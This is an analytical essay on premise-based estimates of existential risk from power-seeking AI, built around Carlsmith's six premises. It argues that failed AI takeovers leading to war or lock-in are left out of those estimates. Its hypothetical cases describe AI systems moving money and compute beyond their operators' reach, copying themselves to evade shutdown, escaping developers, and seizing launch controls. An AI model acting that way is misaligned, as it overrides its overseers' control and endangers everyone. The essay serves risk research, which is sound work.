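# Counting indirect catastrophe pathways in premise-based estimates of AI existential risk

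## What a six-premise estimate of AI risk counts and what it leaves out

An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically and permanently reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, whether or not everyone dies. Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause one, and a few have tried to estimate the probability. One method is the premise-based estimate, in which the forecaster breaks the path to catastrophe into successive premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the probabilities. Readers can then see which premise they disagree with, but the result covers only the one sequence of events that the premises describe.

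A hypothetical case departs from that sequence near its end. An AI system that runs logistics for a large company starts moving money and computing capacity out of its operators' reach, because training gave it an objective its designers didn't intend. It spreads into other firms' networks. The authorities shut it down, but only by switching off data centres and parts of the electricity grid for weeks, at a cost of several trillion dollars. During the outages, two nuclear-armed states each conclude that the other has attacked. The war that follows destroys most of industrial civilization, and the survivors never rebuild it. No AI system holds any power at the end, but the war would not have happened without the AI system's attempt to gain resources. Does a standard estimate of AI risk include this outcome?

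### The six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the estimate that serves best for answering this. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, treats it as a leading formulation of the argument. Its subject is misaligned power-seeking, which means an AI system gaining or keeping power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith's premises all concern the period up to 2070. In plain words, with the credence he gave each in 2021, they are:

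1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. 65 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. 40 percent.
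4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and collectively cause more than 1 trillion dollars of damage (in 2021 dollars). 65 percent.
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40 percent.
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. 95 percent.

The first two premises together have a probability of 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent. The third brings this down to 20.8 percent and the fourth to 13.5 percent. Multiplying by the 40 percent for premise 5 leaves 5.4 percent, and by the 95 percent for premise 6 leaves 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5 percent.

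In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10 percent. He repeats that figure in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The note gives no new credences for the separate premises, so any analysis of individual premises still has to use the 2021 numbers. Carlsmith is unsure of those numbers. When he put low and high values into the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he reports that his central figure moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind that day.

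Each credence after the first is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5 applies only in worlds where the systems exist, the incentives were strong, alignment proved hard and the trillion dollars of damage has already happened. His overall probability that AI systems will disempower humanity by 2070 is 5.4 percent. A forecaster using the method has to imagine living in such a world, including what its history would reveal about the competence of AI developers and governments, and then estimate how likely the next step is. Carlsmith warns that people may do this badly and treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Thorstad, who restates the argument to examine its logic, drops the conditions and presents the premises as free-standing claims. The probabilities of claims in that form could be multiplied together only if the claims were independent.

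### Where the probability goes

Because each premise is either true or false once the earlier ones hold, the argument has the shape of a tree with six forks, and *AI Probability Trees* presents it in that way. At every fork one branch leads on towards catastrophe and the other leads off. Carlsmith's report concentrates on the path that goes all the way. His credences also fix the probability of each place where the path can end:

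| Outcome by 2070 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 false: such systems are not feasible | 1 − 0.65 | 35.0% |
| Premise 2 false: incentives to build them are weak | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13.0% |
| Premise 3 false: alignment is not much harder | 0.52 × 0.60 | 31.2% |
| Premise 4 false: no power-seeking on the trillion-dollar scale | 0.208 × 0.35 | 7.3% |
| Premise 5 false: serious power-seeking, no permanent disempowerment | 0.1352 × 0.60 | 8.1% |
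| Premise 6 false: disempowerment, but no existential catastrophe | 0.0541 × 0.05 | 0.3% |
| All six true | 0.0541 × 0.95 | 5.1% |

The opening case belongs in the premise 5 row, at 8.1 percent. Premises 1 to 4 are true in this case, but premise 5 is false, at least on the natural reading, because humans stopped the AI system and then destroyed their own civilization. The 5 percent estimate therefore excludes it. This part of the tree is the contained branch. A contained episode is an event that puts the world on this branch, meaning misaligned power-seeking that passes the trillion-dollar threshold but does not permanently disempower humanity.

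On Carlsmith's numbers, the contained branch is about 1.6 times as likely as the catastrophe he set out to estimate. That ratio depends only on premises 5 and 6, so assuming that capable AI is further off or that alignment is easier lowers both probabilities in the same proportion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power as a means to those goals, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. If he is right and AI systems seldom seek power at all, the contained branch becomes less likely too. If his argument counts only against power-seeking ambitious enough to disempower humanity, the 5.1 percent estimate falls and some of that probability shifts to the contained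 branch.

Other forecasters put even more probability on the contained branch, where a bid for power fails. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the probabilities that a group of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave for Carlsmith's premises. Their median answers imply a chance of about 10 percent that misaligned power-seeking causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far from Carlsmith's 13.5 percent, and about 0.5 percent that it fully disempowers humanity, about a tenth of his 5.4 percent. Almost all of the difference in the second figure comes from premise 5, where the medians imply a credence of around 5 percent against his 40. As a result, some 9.5 percentage points end on the contained branch, which is about 95 percent of the forecasters' probability of trillion-dollar damage, compared with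 60 percent of Carlsmith's.

The May 2022 revision could have raised or lowered the probability of the contained branch. Suppose Carlsmith's total is now exactly 10 percent. If the whole increase came from the first four premises, the contained branch has risen to about 16 percent. If it came from premise 5 alone, Carlsmith's credence in that premise is now about 78 percent and the contained branch has fallen to about 3 percent.

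### What a contained episode can look like

A "contained" episode can be a disaster on the scale of ones that have already happened, or much worse. The threshold of 1 trillion dollars is, by Carlsmith's comparison, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone 16 trillion. The branch has no upper limit short of permanent disempowerment, so it would include even a period in which AI systems held most of the power in the world, provided that humans later won that power back.

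Carlsmith describes several such outcomes. He finds it plausible that deployed AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will eventually contain and correct the problem after considerable harm. In harder cases, an AI system might have made so many copies of itself that people could remove them only through an extreme reset, such as shutting down the internet and destroying all existing computers. Or it might control weapons that would make continued fighting extremely destructive, so humans settle for sharing power with it. He calls that situation dire and doubts it would be stable, but humans would still have some power, so premise 5 would be false while the arrangement lasted.

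Some of the ways an AI system might seek power would do damage that outlasts the attempt. Carlsmith lists sowing conflict and mistrust to weaken human institutions, compromising governments and financial institutions, and threatening to use biological or nuclear weapons. Even a failed attempt could leave states with less trust in each other and less control over their arsenals. Carlsmith uses the list to show how power-seeking might succeed and how it might run into limits, but he does not ask how a failed attempt would affect the risk of war.

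AI can therefore lead to existential catastrophe by two kinds of pathway. On the direct pathway, which premises 5 and 6 describe, AI systems themselves disempower humanity. On an indirect pathway, a contained episode helps to cause the catastrophe through something else, such as war or lock-in. War can lead to unrecovered collapse, a breakdown of civilization from which humanity never regains its earlier prospects. Lock-in occurs when a political or social order becomes practically permanent and rules out much better futures. For example, a government might take control of all computing after an AI disaster, then use that control to make itself impossible to remove.

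Whether lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one reads the definition. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith notes that a very good future might remain "open" to a totalitarian regime, in that the regime could choose it, however unlikely it is to do so. On that reading, the regime has destroyed no potential. He doesn't resolve this, but his own working definition refers to the paths along which civilization could *realistically* develop, and a lasting tyranny narrows those a great deal.

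How much the contained branch adds to a risk estimate depends on the conditional indirect risk, *r*, which is the probability that a contained episode leads to an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without it. With the 2021 numbers, every 10 percentage points of *r* adds about 0.8 percentage points to total risk.

### Carlsmith's own allowance for the gap

Carlsmith writes that estimates based on his six premises "are lower bounds" even for existential catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, since such a catastrophe can happen without all six being true. He would raise his 5 percent estimate "maybe by a percentage point or two" to allow for this, but he calls the adjustment especially unprincipled.

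In Carlsmith's examples, people might deploy a misaligned system by accident, although nothing about it made deployment attractive, or they might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Systems that lack one of the properties in premise 1 might also seek power anyway. In each example, an early premise fails but AI systems still end up in control. None involves a failed takeover followed by war or collapse. The list ends with "and so on", so Carlsmith has not ruled such cases out, but nothing in his text indicates that he assigned them any probability.

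He explicitly excludes from the extra point or two scenarios that "don't center on misaligned power-seeking", such as those where AI gives power to the wrong people, or where misalignment leads to catastrophe without any power-seeking. The opening case is hard to classify under this rule. Misaligned power-seeking starts the chain of events and human decisions about nuclear weapons finish it, so a reasonable person could say the case centres on either one.

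Shorter versions of the argument make the gap harder to see. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces the six premises to three, the last of which is that misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. He assigns this last premise a probability of 20 percent. The other 80 percent includes both worlds where little went wrong and worlds where humanity shut down a rogue system at ruinous cost. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) condenses the argument into four claims, and disempowerment is again the only route from power-seeking to existential catastrophe.

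The same appendix gives a probability of about 95 percent that humanity avoids the scenario, which is not the same as a 95 percent chance of being safe. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related objection, arguing that the whole decomposition should focus on whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on whether it avoids catastrophe. The reviewer thinks that framing the question around avoiding catastrophe may bias readers towards risk estimates that are too low. The objection is especially strong for the contained branch, where the world has just been through a disaster and may still have the misaligned systems or the means to build more of them.

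Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two could in principle account for the indirect pathways. If all of it did, the implied *r* would be between 12 and 25 percent. That reading is unlikely, because his examples suggest that at least part of the addition is for direct takeovers that happen by an unusual route.

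## Choosing how to score power-seeking that stops short of takeover

A forecaster who wants to add a war like the one in the opening case to a risk estimate first has to decide where in the tree it belongs. That depends on the wording of premise 5, which specifies that nearly all of humanity loses power, but not who has it afterwards.

On the narrow reading, premise 5 is true only if AI systems end up holding the power that humans lost. On the broad reading, it is true whenever humanity permanently loses its power because of AI power-seeking, no matter who or what, if anyone, holds that power afterwards.

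### Two readings of premise 5

Most of the report fits the narrow reading better. When Carlsmith introduces power, he describes humans as disempowered relative to the systems they have built. When he discusses premise 6, he asks whether misaligned AI systems might try to create a good future, which makes sense only if those systems are still running and in charge. His 95 percent estimate for premise 6 therefore assumes a world that AI systems control.

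The best support for the broad reading is in section 6.3, where Carlsmith writes that what matters is "whether *humans* have been left out". Taken alone, that would cover a planet where everyone is dead and no AI system runs. In context, he is arguing that a catastrophe doesn't need a single AI system to rule the world, since many of them could hold power, competing and bargaining with one another, while humans had no say. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have little power relative to humans even though no one person or institution governs them.

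The same section lists extinction as one way humans could be disempowered. Possible mechanisms include nuclear weapons, biological weapons, and AI systems' indifference to the food, water and air that people need. In each example the AI systems cause the destruction themselves, unlike in a war that human states start and fight.

Suppose an AI system releases an engineered virus that kills everyone, then stops running a month later when the power stations fail. No AI system ends up with any power, so a strict narrow reading makes premise 5 false and classifies human extinction as a "contained" episode. It's more sensible to say that premise 5 is true if AI systems themselves take or destroy humanity's power, even if they don't last long afterwards. The three-premise version in the appendix suggests this reading, because its wording requires the misaligned systems to do the disempowering but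 not to survive it.

With that repair, the two readings sort the main outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Premise 5, narrow reading | Premise 5, broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system kills everyone, then stops running | True | True |
| A failed bid for power leads human states into a war that kills everyone and destroys the AI system | False | True |
| The same war leaves survivors who never rebuild | False | Unclear: they have lost most of what humanity could do, but nobody rules them |
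| A small group uses emergency powers against AI to rule permanently | False | True, if the rulers are few enough that "nearly all" humans have lost power |
| A permanent world order with wide popular support rules out much better futures | False | False |

The two readings differ most on the war that kills everyone. Under the broad reading, the 5 percent estimate already includes it. Under the narrow reading, the war is an existential catastrophe on the contained branch, and the estimate leaves it out. Even the broad reading of premise 5 misses some indirect pathways, as the last row shows.

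Carlsmith acknowledges that people who disagree about a premise may have different things in mind. He thinks the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment is less ambiguous, but it is unclear whether the war case counts as such disempowerment. Two forecasters with identical expectations about the future could give different credences for premise 5 because one counts such wars and the other doesn't. The narrow reading is better for estimating indirect pathways separately. A forecaster who prefers the broad reading has to subtract the probability of these wars and dictatorships from the credence for premise 5 before adding it anywhere else.

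### What counts towards the trillion dollars

Premise 4 raises a similar problem because the report has no rule for how far along the chain of consequences to count damage. Suppose an AI system breaks into a military network to get computing time and does a few million dollars of harm. Officers mistake the disruption for the start of an attack, and a nuclear war follows. If the war damage counts, the incident far exceeds the high-impact threshold and belongs on the contained branch. If it doesn't count, premise 4 is false and the incident belongs in the 7.3 percent row of the outcome table. An estimate of *r*, the conditional indirect risk, would then miss the incident, because *r* applies only to contained episodes.

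Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4 suggest that he had direct damage in mind. One reason is that misaligned systems may have limited capabilities, which would limit the harm they do. But a weak system can still start a war, so this reason is much weaker if war damage counts. On the other hand, the Covid-19 figure he gives for comparison includes economic losses as well as illness and death.

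The choice affects *r* as well as premise 4. Suppose *r* is 5 percent when war damage doesn't count, and that in 1 percent of the worlds in the 7.3 percent row, a small incident starts a war from which civilization never recovers. If we ignore lesser wars, moving those worlds onto the contained branch only increases the branch from 8.1 to 8.2 percent. But it raises *r* to about 5.8 percent, because the catastrophe happened in every world that moves. The total risk stays the same as long as the forecaster counts those worlds somewhere.

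A workable rule is to count the damage that AI systems do and the damage caused by stopping them, and to stop counting where a separate human conflict begins. Damage from stopping them has to count because most of the damage in the opening case came from the authorities switching off data centres and parts of the grid. A rule that counted only the AI system's own actions might put even that case below the threshold. Under this rule, the estimate needs a separate line for small incidents that start wars.

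### Four ways to report the risk

The simplest method is to leave the six-premise product as it is and call it a lower bound, as Carlsmith does. This makes clear that some routes are missing without requiring the forecaster to take a view on war or lock-in. But it doesn't show how much is missing, since "at least 5 percent" is consistent with both 5.2 percent and 30 percent. The qualification is also easy to lose. Carlsmith first states the product as the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking AI by 2070, before adjusting it upwards. The bound also depends on the credences behind it. If his 40 percent for premise 3 is far too high, the true total could be below 5 percent even with every indirect pathway included. A lower bound is enough when a higher figure wouldn't change the decision, for example when a funder already considers 5 percent a sufficient reason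 to act.

A forecaster can instead add a lump sum, like Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, offers a way to give such a sum more structure. It splits the probability of a disaster X according to whether an argument A is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

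The second term of the sum is the extra risk from the argument being wrong. Both of its factors are very hard to estimate, but we can calculate how large they would have to be to matter. In the collider case, suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent for the risk to be acceptable.

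The same arithmetic works for Carlsmith's estimate if A stands for "all six premises are true" and X for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The probability of A is about 5 percent, and if A is true then X is certain. Adding one or two percentage points to the estimate therefore implies a chance of between 1.1 and 2.1 percent of X in the other 95 percent of worlds. But that chance is an average that hides large differences between those worlds. In more than a third of them nobody can build the relevant systems, while in others an AI system has just done a trillion dollars of damage.

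A lump sum also stays fixed when the premise probabilities change. If a forecaster halves the probability of premise 1, the contained branch becomes half as likely, but an added 1.5 points remains 1.5 points. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave about 30 percent for the six premises together and 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe that AI helps to bring about. The gap of 5 to 10 points presumably includes misuse and other pathways, so a reader can't tell how much of it comes from failed takeovers. Lump sums are best kept for odd cases that are each too unlikely to be worth modelling.

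The remaining two methods both require an estimate of *r*. One widens premise 5 to read "some of this power-seeking will lead to existential catastrophe". This removes the question of who holds power afterwards and makes premise 6 redundant. With Carlsmith's numbers and an *r* of 10 percent, the widened premise has a probability of 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 44 percent, and the total rises from 5.1 to 5.9 percent.

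The words "lead to" are a problem because they can include very remote causes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the loss of much of the value of humanity's future. She points out that this definition would count helping someone across the road as an existential catastrophe if the delay changed which people were later born and, a century later, one of them set up a permanent dictatorship.

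A trillion-dollar disaster would change who is born, so without some limit, almost any later catastrophe would count as something the AI episode led to. One possible limit is to count only losses that are part of the event itself. Greaves rejects this because even in standard examples, such as early extinction, most of the loss is spread over the whole future. She suggests instead that the causal chain might have to be predictable, or robust to small changes in the starting conditions, although she thinks this leads naturally to a definition in terms of expected value. A forecaster can use her test without settling the definition. A nuclear war that breaks out because an AI episode has blinded early-warning systems passes the test, but a catastrophe caused by a dictator who happened to be born because of the episode does not. The forecaster also needs a comparison with a world in which the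 episode never happened.

The widened premise also complicates the 2070 deadline in Carlsmith's premises, because people living soon after a collapse or a totalitarian takeover could not know whether it was permanent. It makes sense to require the AI episode and the resulting war or takeover to begin by 2070, and to treat permanence as a forecast about what follows.

Even with these repairs, the widened premise combines different risks in one number. A credence of 44 percent might be 38 points of takeover and 6 of indirect catastrophe, or 20 and 24. Better methods for shutting down rogue systems would reduce the takeover risk but might not reduce the risk of a war that starts during the shutdown. Widening the premise is most useful in a survey, where respondents have time to answer one question but not to work through a tree.

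The last option is to give contained episodes their own branch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general form. If C is a specified civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E is the set of existential outcomes under study, then P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C). The two cases cannot overlap, and the sum requires no independence assumption. The paper adds that anyone who drops the second term must explicitly assume that it is zero.

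For the six-premise estimate, the sum looks like this:

total risk = 0.0541 × 0.95 + 0.0811 × *r* + remainder

The first term is the direct pathway and the second is the contained branch. The remainder covers catastrophes in which one of the first four premises is false, including wars that begin with incidents below the high-impact threshold. With *r* at 10 percent and the remainder at zero, the total is again 5.9 percent, now separated into 5.1 points from takeover and 0.8 from the contained branch. A reader who rejects the 10 percent figure can replace it without changing the other inputs.

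This method can make an estimate look more precise than the guess for *r* that goes into it, and people may forget the remainder because it has no number attached. A forecaster who reads premise 5 broadly will count some wars twice. The separate branches may also share causes, such as weak governments, which could make both takeover and war more likely. This method is still the best of the four when the indirect pathways are themselves in question, because it is the only one that gives them a visible and adjustable size.

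### Whether chains of premises understate risk

All four methods keep Carlsmith's chain of premises, and some critics think the chain itself makes the estimates too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares (2021) accuses the report of the multiple-stage fallacy. If a forecaster splits a claim into *n* steps and gives each about 50 percent to seem reasonably uncertain, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the claim is, or about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worries that the credences mostly result from this habit.

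Soares argues that forecasters should pay more attention to alternative routes to the same outcome and make their credences much more extreme as they move along the chain of premises. If the first few surprising steps have come true, whatever caused them probably still applies and makes the later steps likely too. Soares thinks he hasn't fully corrected for the problem himself. His quick credences multiply to 77 percent for the three-premise version of the argument and 69 percent for the six-premise version. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the general contrast in terms of sets. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the intersection of six conditions, all of which must hold, while Soares, in a later essay, treats it as a union of several conditions, any of which is enough.

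Lifland's objection supports the same conclusion. He argues that the premises should focus on reaching a safe state, which he compares to a winning position in a board game. In a safe state *no* actor deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and that is harder to achieve when many actors can build one. Very high credences for the later premises might then be right, though people hesitate to give them because they look overconfident. Carlsmith answered that asking about near-ideal outcomes would bring in misuse, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI, but he agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys disempowering systems is important. Lifland responded that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them.

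After a rogue system has been stopped, the two main dangers are that a second AI system succeeds where the first failed and that two nuclear powers blame each other for the damage and go to war. The second system's success would still make premise 5 true, because the premise concerns power-seeking in aggregate, but the war would not, at least on the narrow reading.

Carlsmith's main defence against Soares is that some claims do need many things to go right, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Breaking that prediction into parts is the correct way to see how unlikely it is. He thinks the skill lies in finding how many separate conditions an argument has and making any common cause a premise of its own. One possible common cause he mentions is general civilizational incompetence. This factor is hard to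 relate to *r*, because a trillion-dollar disaster is some evidence that a society is incompetent, but stopping the AI system afterwards is evidence that it is not.

Carlsmith also denies that his premises miss many routes to catastrophe. He writes to Soares that trillion-dollar damage, full disempowerment, and the claim that disempowerment is a catastrophe are "implied by basically any X-catastrophe story". He thinks that a catastrophe in which a premise is false is more likely to involve weak incentives, or alignment that was easy but that people still failed to achieve. He doubts that such cases make up as much as half of the risk.

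The claim is nearly true by definition for direct takeovers. On the narrow reading, it is false for every indirect pathway, because an indirect pathway is one in which premise 5 is false. On the broad reading, it is true for a war that kills everyone, doubtful for a collapse with survivors, and false for a popular but permanent bad order. The claim about premise 4 is false on either reading if a small incident starts the war and war damage doesn't count. Carlsmith was writing about catastrophes from power-seeking and may not have meant to include indirect pathways. In that case, his reply is a good defence of the six premises as an account of takeover, but it gives no reason to think that the risk from indirect pathways is small.

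In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives an example that shows the gap. He imagines a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humans bring it under control by turning off the entire internet. He expects an extreme backlash, perhaps with countries threatening to bomb others that build large computing clusters, and offers this as evidence that the world would respond strongly to a warning. But this backlash might also involve nuclear-armed states threatening each other with war, even though humans had contained the AI.

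Soares's own view weakens the argument for worrying about power-seeking that stops short of takeover. He thinks very few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He gives the first four premises a joint probability of about 73 percent, and premise 5 a probability of 95 percent if those four hold. That leaves about 3.6 percent for power-seeking that is contained. Even if every contained episode ended in catastrophe, his total would rise only from 69 percent to about 73. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he was considering a revision to premise 5 that would link the two levels of damage more closely. So a critic who thinks the six-premise estimate is far too low may have less reason than Carlsmith to add indirect pathways.

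A long chain of premises can still give a high probability if the credence in each premise is high. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of seven events, and it acknowledges, while defending this method, that it can miss parallel routes to the same outcome. As a check, the paper applies the same seven events to the year 2100 and gets about 41 percent, which requires an average of about 88 percent per event.

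Lists of alternative routes have the opposite bias. Soares himself notes that if any one of *n* conditions is enough for an outcome and each is given a probability of about 50 percent, the outcome's probability approaches certainty as *n* grows. Much smaller probabilities can inflate *r* in the same way. A forecaster who gives war, collapse and lock-in a 10 percent chance each, and treats them as independent, gets an *r* of 27 percent. If the forecaster then splits each into two variants and gives every variant 10 percent, *r* rises to 47 percent, although nothing about the world has changed.

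The contained branch is exposed to both biases because it is a chain of four premises followed by several possible routes. Shortening the chain or lengthening the list of routes would only exchange one bias for the other. For the whole argument, Soares advises building a case for survival in the same form as the case for catastrophe, then reconciling the two. A smaller version of that check works for *r*. The forecaster first estimates the chance that a world which has just stopped a trillion-dollar AI disaster avoids every existential catastrophe the disaster might cause. Then, without looking at that answer, the forecaster estimates the chance of catastrophe through each route. If the first estimate is 95 percent and the routes add up to 27 percent, at least one of the estimates is wrong, and the forecaster has to find out which before putting a value for *r* into the formula.

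## Separating these pathways from misuse and structural risk

The value of *r* depends on which catastrophes a forecaster counts. A nuclear war that follows a failed AI takeover has several causes, including the AI system, the leaders who order the launches, and the rivalry that led each side to expect an attack. Researchers who study AI misuse or AI's effects on relations between states could reasonably include the same war in their own estimates. An estimate of the risk from misaligned power-seeking therefore needs a rule for which catastrophes to count.

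### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk often divide it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe accidents as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that crashes because it misread its surroundings. Misuse is harm from people using AI unethically, for example by making fake videos to disrupt politics. They argue that this division leaves out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives so that even careful and well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

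The European railways of 1914 are a proposed historical example of structural risk. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a world war, although historians still argue over how much this mattered. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly raise the risk of nuclear war. Better data analysis might let one state track another's missile submarines, and a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to strike first. The resulting war might be fought without any AI systems.

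Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that people who look only for accidents and misuse tend to stop at the last step before the harm. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, and their reasons for doing so were a structural cause of the accident. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

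A single chain of events can involve accident, misuse and structural risk. Suppose that during the blackouts in the opening case, extremists used AI to fake footage of a missile launch. The logistics system's behaviour was an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, the footage was misuse, and each side's fear of losing its weapons in a first strike was structural. Removing any one of these might have prevented the war.

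*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective that people can take on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural. The post still separates AI risks that have structural causes, like the Uber crash, from "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, like a nuclear war that starts because AI has made submarines easier to find. Indirect pathways resemble the submarine example because the final harm comes from human weapons or governments, but in these pathways AI contributes through a failed bid for power.

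The labels also vary between authors. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat accidents and misuse as one route to human extinction and AI systems with misaligned goals as another. The logistics system is an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme but not in theirs. A forecaster who sorts catastrophes by label will get different totals depending on whose labels they use.

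### A test with three questions

It is easier to sort catastrophes by asking what happened:

1. Did misaligned power-seeking occur?
2. Would the catastrophe have happened without it?
3. Did AI systems end up in control?

The power-seeking question uses Carlsmith's definition of misalignment, which excludes ordinary mistakes. He gives the example of a system that is meant to make money on the stock market but loses it because it wrongly predicts a share price. The loss is unintended, but the system isn't misaligned, because it was trying to do the right thing. Its failure is like that of an employee who gives a bad presentation, rather than one who pursues a different aim by stealing from the company.

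On the control question, the answer is also yes if AI systems destroyed humanity's power and then stopped running, as with the engineered virus in the discussion of premise 5. The answers combine as follows:

| Misaligned power-seeking? | AI systems in control? | Catastrophe without the power-seeking? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Out of scope |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Direct |
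| Yes | No | No | Indirect |
| Yes | No | Yes | Out of scope |

The counterfactual question is essential for indirect cases because it is part of the definition of *r*. It makes no difference to direct cases, since Carlsmith's premises are about whether AI systems disempower humanity, and they remain true even if an unrelated pandemic would have ended civilization a year later.

"Out of scope" means the catastrophe belongs in another estimate, such as one for misuse or for the ordinary risk of nuclear war. It may still be more likely than anything the forecaster includes. The trillion-dollar threshold determines only whether an indirect case goes on the contained branch or in the remainder, not whether the case is in scope.

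### Seven cases

Each case below ends in an existential catastrophe. The answers given seem the most natural ones for a simple version of each case.

| Case | Misaligned power-seeking? | Catastrophe without it? | AI systems in control? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system breaks into a military network to get computing power. The victim blames a rival state and a nuclear war follows. | Yes | No | No | Indirect |
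| An AI system provokes a war so that it can take power while the states fight. It fails, but civilization collapses. | Yes | No | No | Indirect |
| An AI system escapes from its developer. Terrorists find a copy and use it to design a pathogen. | Yes | No, if they had nothing as good | No | Indirect |
| A military AI system escalates a crisis as its operators instructed. | No | Not relevant | No | Out of scope |
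| After a contained episode, states speed up their race to build advanced AI, and the race ends in war. | Yes | No, if the episode caused the extra speed | No | Indirect |
| A government uses a contained episode to justify emergency powers and never gives them up. | Yes | No, if it had no other pretext | No | Indirect |
| Many small AI failures erode institutions until a shock brings them down. | Mostly no | Not relevant | No | Mostly out of scope |

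Careful people could disagree about every row. On the power-seeking question, the most difficult disagreements concern the military system. Suppose it is set to answer any attack within seconds, detects a launch and fires. If the launch was real, the system did what its operators wanted. If it mistook a reflection for a missile, it made the same kind of error as the stock trader. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how escalation can emerge from automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information, without any AI system deciding to start a conflict. The reason for setting up a machine this way may be structural. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put it at a disadvantage.

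The answer is less clear when the orders are vague. Suppose the operators told the system to preserve the country's ability to retaliate, and it locked the commanders out of the launch controls because they might have ordered it to stand down. It followed the wording of its instructions but took power that nobody meant to give it. This should count as misaligned power-seeking, because the definition depends on what the designers intended. Someone who thinks the operators just gave bad orders would disagree, and Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems.

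Another difficult case for Carlsmith is designers who expect a system to seek power in ways they don't want, but deploy it anyway. He counts the system's behaviour as unintended, though he says this choice isn't particularly principled. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives a finer scale taken from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Under Carlsmith's rule, only intent puts a case out of scope. A company that recklessly deploys a dangerous system therefore still risks misaligned power-seeking, even if a court would hold its executives responsible.

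In the terrorist case, the answer depends on how the system got out. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for a system that breaks out of its training environment or gains influence there that its developers meant to deny it. The case is purely misuse if the terrorists stole the system, but misaligned power-seeking occurred if the system copied itself onto outside servers so that nobody could shut it down. The terrorists might then retrain an escaped copy until it does whatever they ask, and the attack itself would involve no misalignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats misuse and misalignment as distinguishable mechanisms that can coexist, and here they occur one after the other. A sorter who considers only the attack will call it misuse. Under the three questions, the case is indirect as long as the terrorists could not have built the pathogen with a system available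 elsewhere. The escape itself may have done very little damage, so under the damage rule set out earlier this case would usually go in the remainder.

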